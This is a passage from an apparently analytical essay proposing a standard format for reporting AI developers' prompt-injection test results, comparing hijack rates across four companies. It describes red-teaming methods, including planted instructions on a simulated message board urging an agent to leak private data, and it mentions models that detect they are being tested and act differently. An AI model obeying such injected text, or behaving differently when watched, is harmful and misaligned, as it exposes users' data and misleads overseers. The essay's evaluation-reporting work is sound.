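| Consequence and permissions | Blank | Theft or destruction of data, system compromise and unauthorised payments. Blank: a rate for each, and the agent's permissions |
| Tester and funding | Anthropic's internal test. Blank: who employed the red-teamers | A collaboration with Gray Swan. Blank: who paid |
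| Known exclusions | Cowork with auto mode off; a bug bounty that wasn't ready | Blank |
| Changes since the last report | "Largely the same" agent tests as for the two previous models. Blank: the differences | A dated change log; two older tests retired; figures for older models may come from later versions. Blank: which figures |

Neither company left many fields completely blank. Most of the problems are in partly completed fields, which give readers enough to feel informed but omit details they need. For example, "Safeguards on" doesn't tell a company that wants to build its own agent on Astra whether it will get those safeguards.

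Anthropic fully reported its unit of counting, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, or 1,290 attempts in total. Readers can therefore calculate the missing margin of error, which runs from zero to about 2.3% of scenarios. They can't do the same for OpenAI's 8.5%, because OpenAI didn't report the number of scenarios. If there were 37, as in the similar set that Anthropic used in September, the margin could be as wide as nine percentage points either way. OpenAI knows how to report this uncertainty, since the same card gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

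The most important gap in Anthropic's record is the source of the browser attacks. In July, Anthropic called the browser test "adaptive" but didn't say which model the red-teamers had adapted their attacks to. If it was Claude Opus 4.7, as it was for the version of the test in Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1, then nobody had adapted an attack to Opus 5, and the zero result is weaker evidence of security than most readers would have thought.

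In the September card, Anthropic put the chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts at 1.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark. The card also gives raw counts, which show how uncertain that figure is. Attacks succeeded in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself and in one of the 1,653 runs that safety filters had passed to an older model, so the 1.0% rests on five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the expected number of successes could be anywhere from about two to twelve. Fable 5.1 still did very well, but a buyer shouldn't read much into the difference between 1.0% and, say, 1.5% for a future model.

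### Four developers since June

In June 2026, VentureBeat published a seven-row grid comparing what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about prompt injection. The figures included a robustness score of 0.963 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a hijack rate of 31.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The gap between OpenAI's 0.963 and the 31.5% can't be attributed to the models, because the two results differ in at least four fields of the record. The 0.963 was for connectors, and OpenAI used attacks it already knew about. The 31.5% was for a browser without safeguards, where professional red-teamers had ten attempts per scenario. VentureBeat warned against converting the 0.963 into a 3.7% failure rate and concluding that OpenAI's model was more than eight times as hard to hijack.

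The robustness score also hid a regression. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998, so the failure rate rose more than 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI didn't present this as a regression, whereas Anthropic said openly that its own coding results had got worse.

Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection for Gemini 3 but gave no rate. VentureBeat found none in Google DeepMind's model cards or in the separate reports that contain its full safety evaluation results. For Meta, VentureBeat looked only at the open Llama models. Meta had tested a set of add-on guardrails on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. A customer who runs a Llama model without those guardrails can't rely on that result.

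The picture has improved since June, mainly because results for all four companies now exist on Gray Swan's benchmark. These are the estimated chances of a hijack within 15 attempts:

| Model | Rate | Attacks in the set | Who published it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 1,804 | Anthropic, September | Misuse filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
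| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 1,810 | OpenAI, September | On, but not named |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | 1,804 | Anthropic, September | Unknown to Anthropic |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | 1,130 | Anthropic, July | Unknown to Anthropic |

Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is probably real, since the two sets of attacks are nearly the same size and only Astra is described as having its safeguards enabled. The order of Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash could easily be due to chance. Muse Spark was tested on the older and apparently easier set of attacks, so its rate on the newer set would probably be higher.

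The figures for Google and Meta in this table come from Anthropic, a competitor. Gray Swan ran the September tests, which helps, but Anthropic chose which results to print. Anthropic calls Gemini 3.7 Flash the most robust of the other companies' models, at 9.2%, although OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic must either have left Astra out or have a higher rate for it, and a "known exclusions" field would have made clear which. The September card does disclose that Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on desktop tasks, where Fable 5.1 was most often hijacked. This exclusion is important because Qwen's overall rate might make it look more robust than it is.

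The benchmark doesn't treat browsing as a separate surface, so a company that wants a browser agent is only slightly better off than in June. Anthropic still publishes a browser rate, but the company can't compare that rate with any of the figures above.

OpenAI does have a relevant test, but a buyer could easily miss it because the card reports it under alignment rather than prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to do things such as disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in real use. Still, it is far above Sol's 3.77% failure rate against indirect attacks in OpenAI's main internal test. Anyone who had recorded the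 channel for each result would have listed the two together.

The date results are published also matters. Anthropic published a comparison with the public version of Sol on 24 July. On 5 August, TechRepublic reported that OpenAI had added prompt injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. Customers could therefore use the model before OpenAI's own figures were available.

Google has measured attack success rates before. According to SecurityWeek, its researchers attacked an email agent with a method that generates many attacks, discards the failures and builds on the most promising ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The second figure is still alarming, but it comes with a surface, a channel and a named attack method. VentureBeat found less detail than this for Gemini 3.

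Anthropic's cards keep changing too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. Their card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At this pace, any comparison of the four companies will be out of date within a few months, but a standard format would let someone update it in an afternoon.

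### Would the record be too much work?

System cards come out at the last minute, and McCaslin and colleagues note that in-house teams and outside testers often work under intense time pressure because developers release models on tight commercial schedules. The prompt injection tables for coding, desktop and browser use in Anthropic's July card contain 42 results, one for each combination of surface, model, reasoning setting and safeguards. Filling in twelve fields for each result would mean 504 entries.

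Most of those entries would be identical, though. All 14 browser results have the same attackers, scenarios and success criterion, so one record could cover the whole table, with the counts and settings listed row by row. STREAM has more than twice as many criteria, and its reporting template is three pages long, while Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 ran to 244. A developer must already know which version it tested and how many attempts it made. Recording these details in a fixed order may even save time, because nobody has to decide what to include each time.

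This answer works for Anthropic and OpenAI but less well for small companies. A start-up that sells an agent for dentists may never have tested it against prompt injection. It could fill in the record in ten minutes, but most of the entries would be "not measured". To replace them with numbers, the start-up would have to hire attackers and build realistic scenarios, which could cost more than it earns from the product. If large customers insisted on a complete record, they might buy only from the biggest developers. The start-up could reuse the model developer's results if it labelled them as the developer's, but those wouldn't cover its own tools and permissions.

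### Would developers just tick the boxes?

A developer could fill in all twelve fields perfectly for a very easy test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in STREAM, which they say addresses the quality of reporting, not of the underlying evaluation.

The record makes it harder to pass off an easy test as a difficult one. If one developer reports "one attempt per scenario, with attacks published in 2024" and a competitor reports 200 attempts with new attacks, a security specialist would notice at once that the first test was weaker and could warn everybody else. People have begun to check reports this way using STREAM's criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

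But someone without that expertise may see twelve completed fields and conclude that the agent is safe. Developers can also run ten tests and publish a complete record for only the best one. McCaslin and colleagues list similar tricks that researchers have documented, such as testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or comparing a new model with a rival's outdated scores. Developers are supposed to disclose withheld results in the exclusions field, but outsiders can't check this without access to the company's files.

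A fuller form also wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen, another of their examples, from cheating on emissions tests of its diesel cars. With AI, a test can mislead even when nobody at the company intends it to, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Anthropic tries to measure this in its general audits of model behaviour by looking for signs inside the model that awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits aren't prompt injection tests, so the effect on hijack rates could be large or negligible. A developer that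 hasn't checked should say so under "known exclusions".

### Is it too early for a standard?

Attacks on agents change quickly. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem you "solve" and move on from. Anthropic and OpenAI have both retired tests because recent models did too well on them. If a standards body had made the connectors test compulsory in April, OpenAI would still have to run a test it no longer finds informative.

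The record avoids this mistake because it specifies how a developer describes a test but leaves the choice of test open. A new attack method would go in the same field as an old one. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it as practices improve, and CVSS has been revised several times since 2005. If developers wait, every card they publish without these details will make it harder to tell later whether agents became more secure.

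Still, even a format for descriptions makes assumptions about what an agent is, and some of them could soon be wrong. The "system and version" field assumes that one model does the work. In Anthropic's September tests, safety filters sent about 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs on the Gray Swan benchmark to Opus 4.8, including roughly half of the coding runs. A form designed in July might have had no place to record that. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run all the time, to the Astra card. "Attempts per scenario" may not mean much for an agent that reads strangers' messages continuously for months. A voluntary form can change within weeks, but a statute would take much longer, so legislators would do better to require a current record than to list its fields in the law.

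### Would it help attackers?

Nobody has to include the text of an attack in the record, and most of the fields are useless to a criminal. For the few sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave them out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then adds a statement to the report. This is realistic for the largest companies, several of which already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

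Two of the fields are harder to defend on these grounds. An accurate entry under "surface and channel" could point attackers to a weak channel, and one under "known exclusions" lists what nobody has tested. The developer could delay those entries for a few weeks, but deployers would be exposed in the meantime without knowing it.

The third-party arrangement may also not cover many vendors. Government institutes have an obvious reason to examine tests about biological weapons, but they are much less likely to have the staff to check whether thirty vendors of email agents had good reasons for withholding a channel. For most of those vendors, the choice would be between publishing the detail and letting the company keep it secret without any outside check. Publishing usually seems better, since attackers can test a channel more easily than most deployers can.
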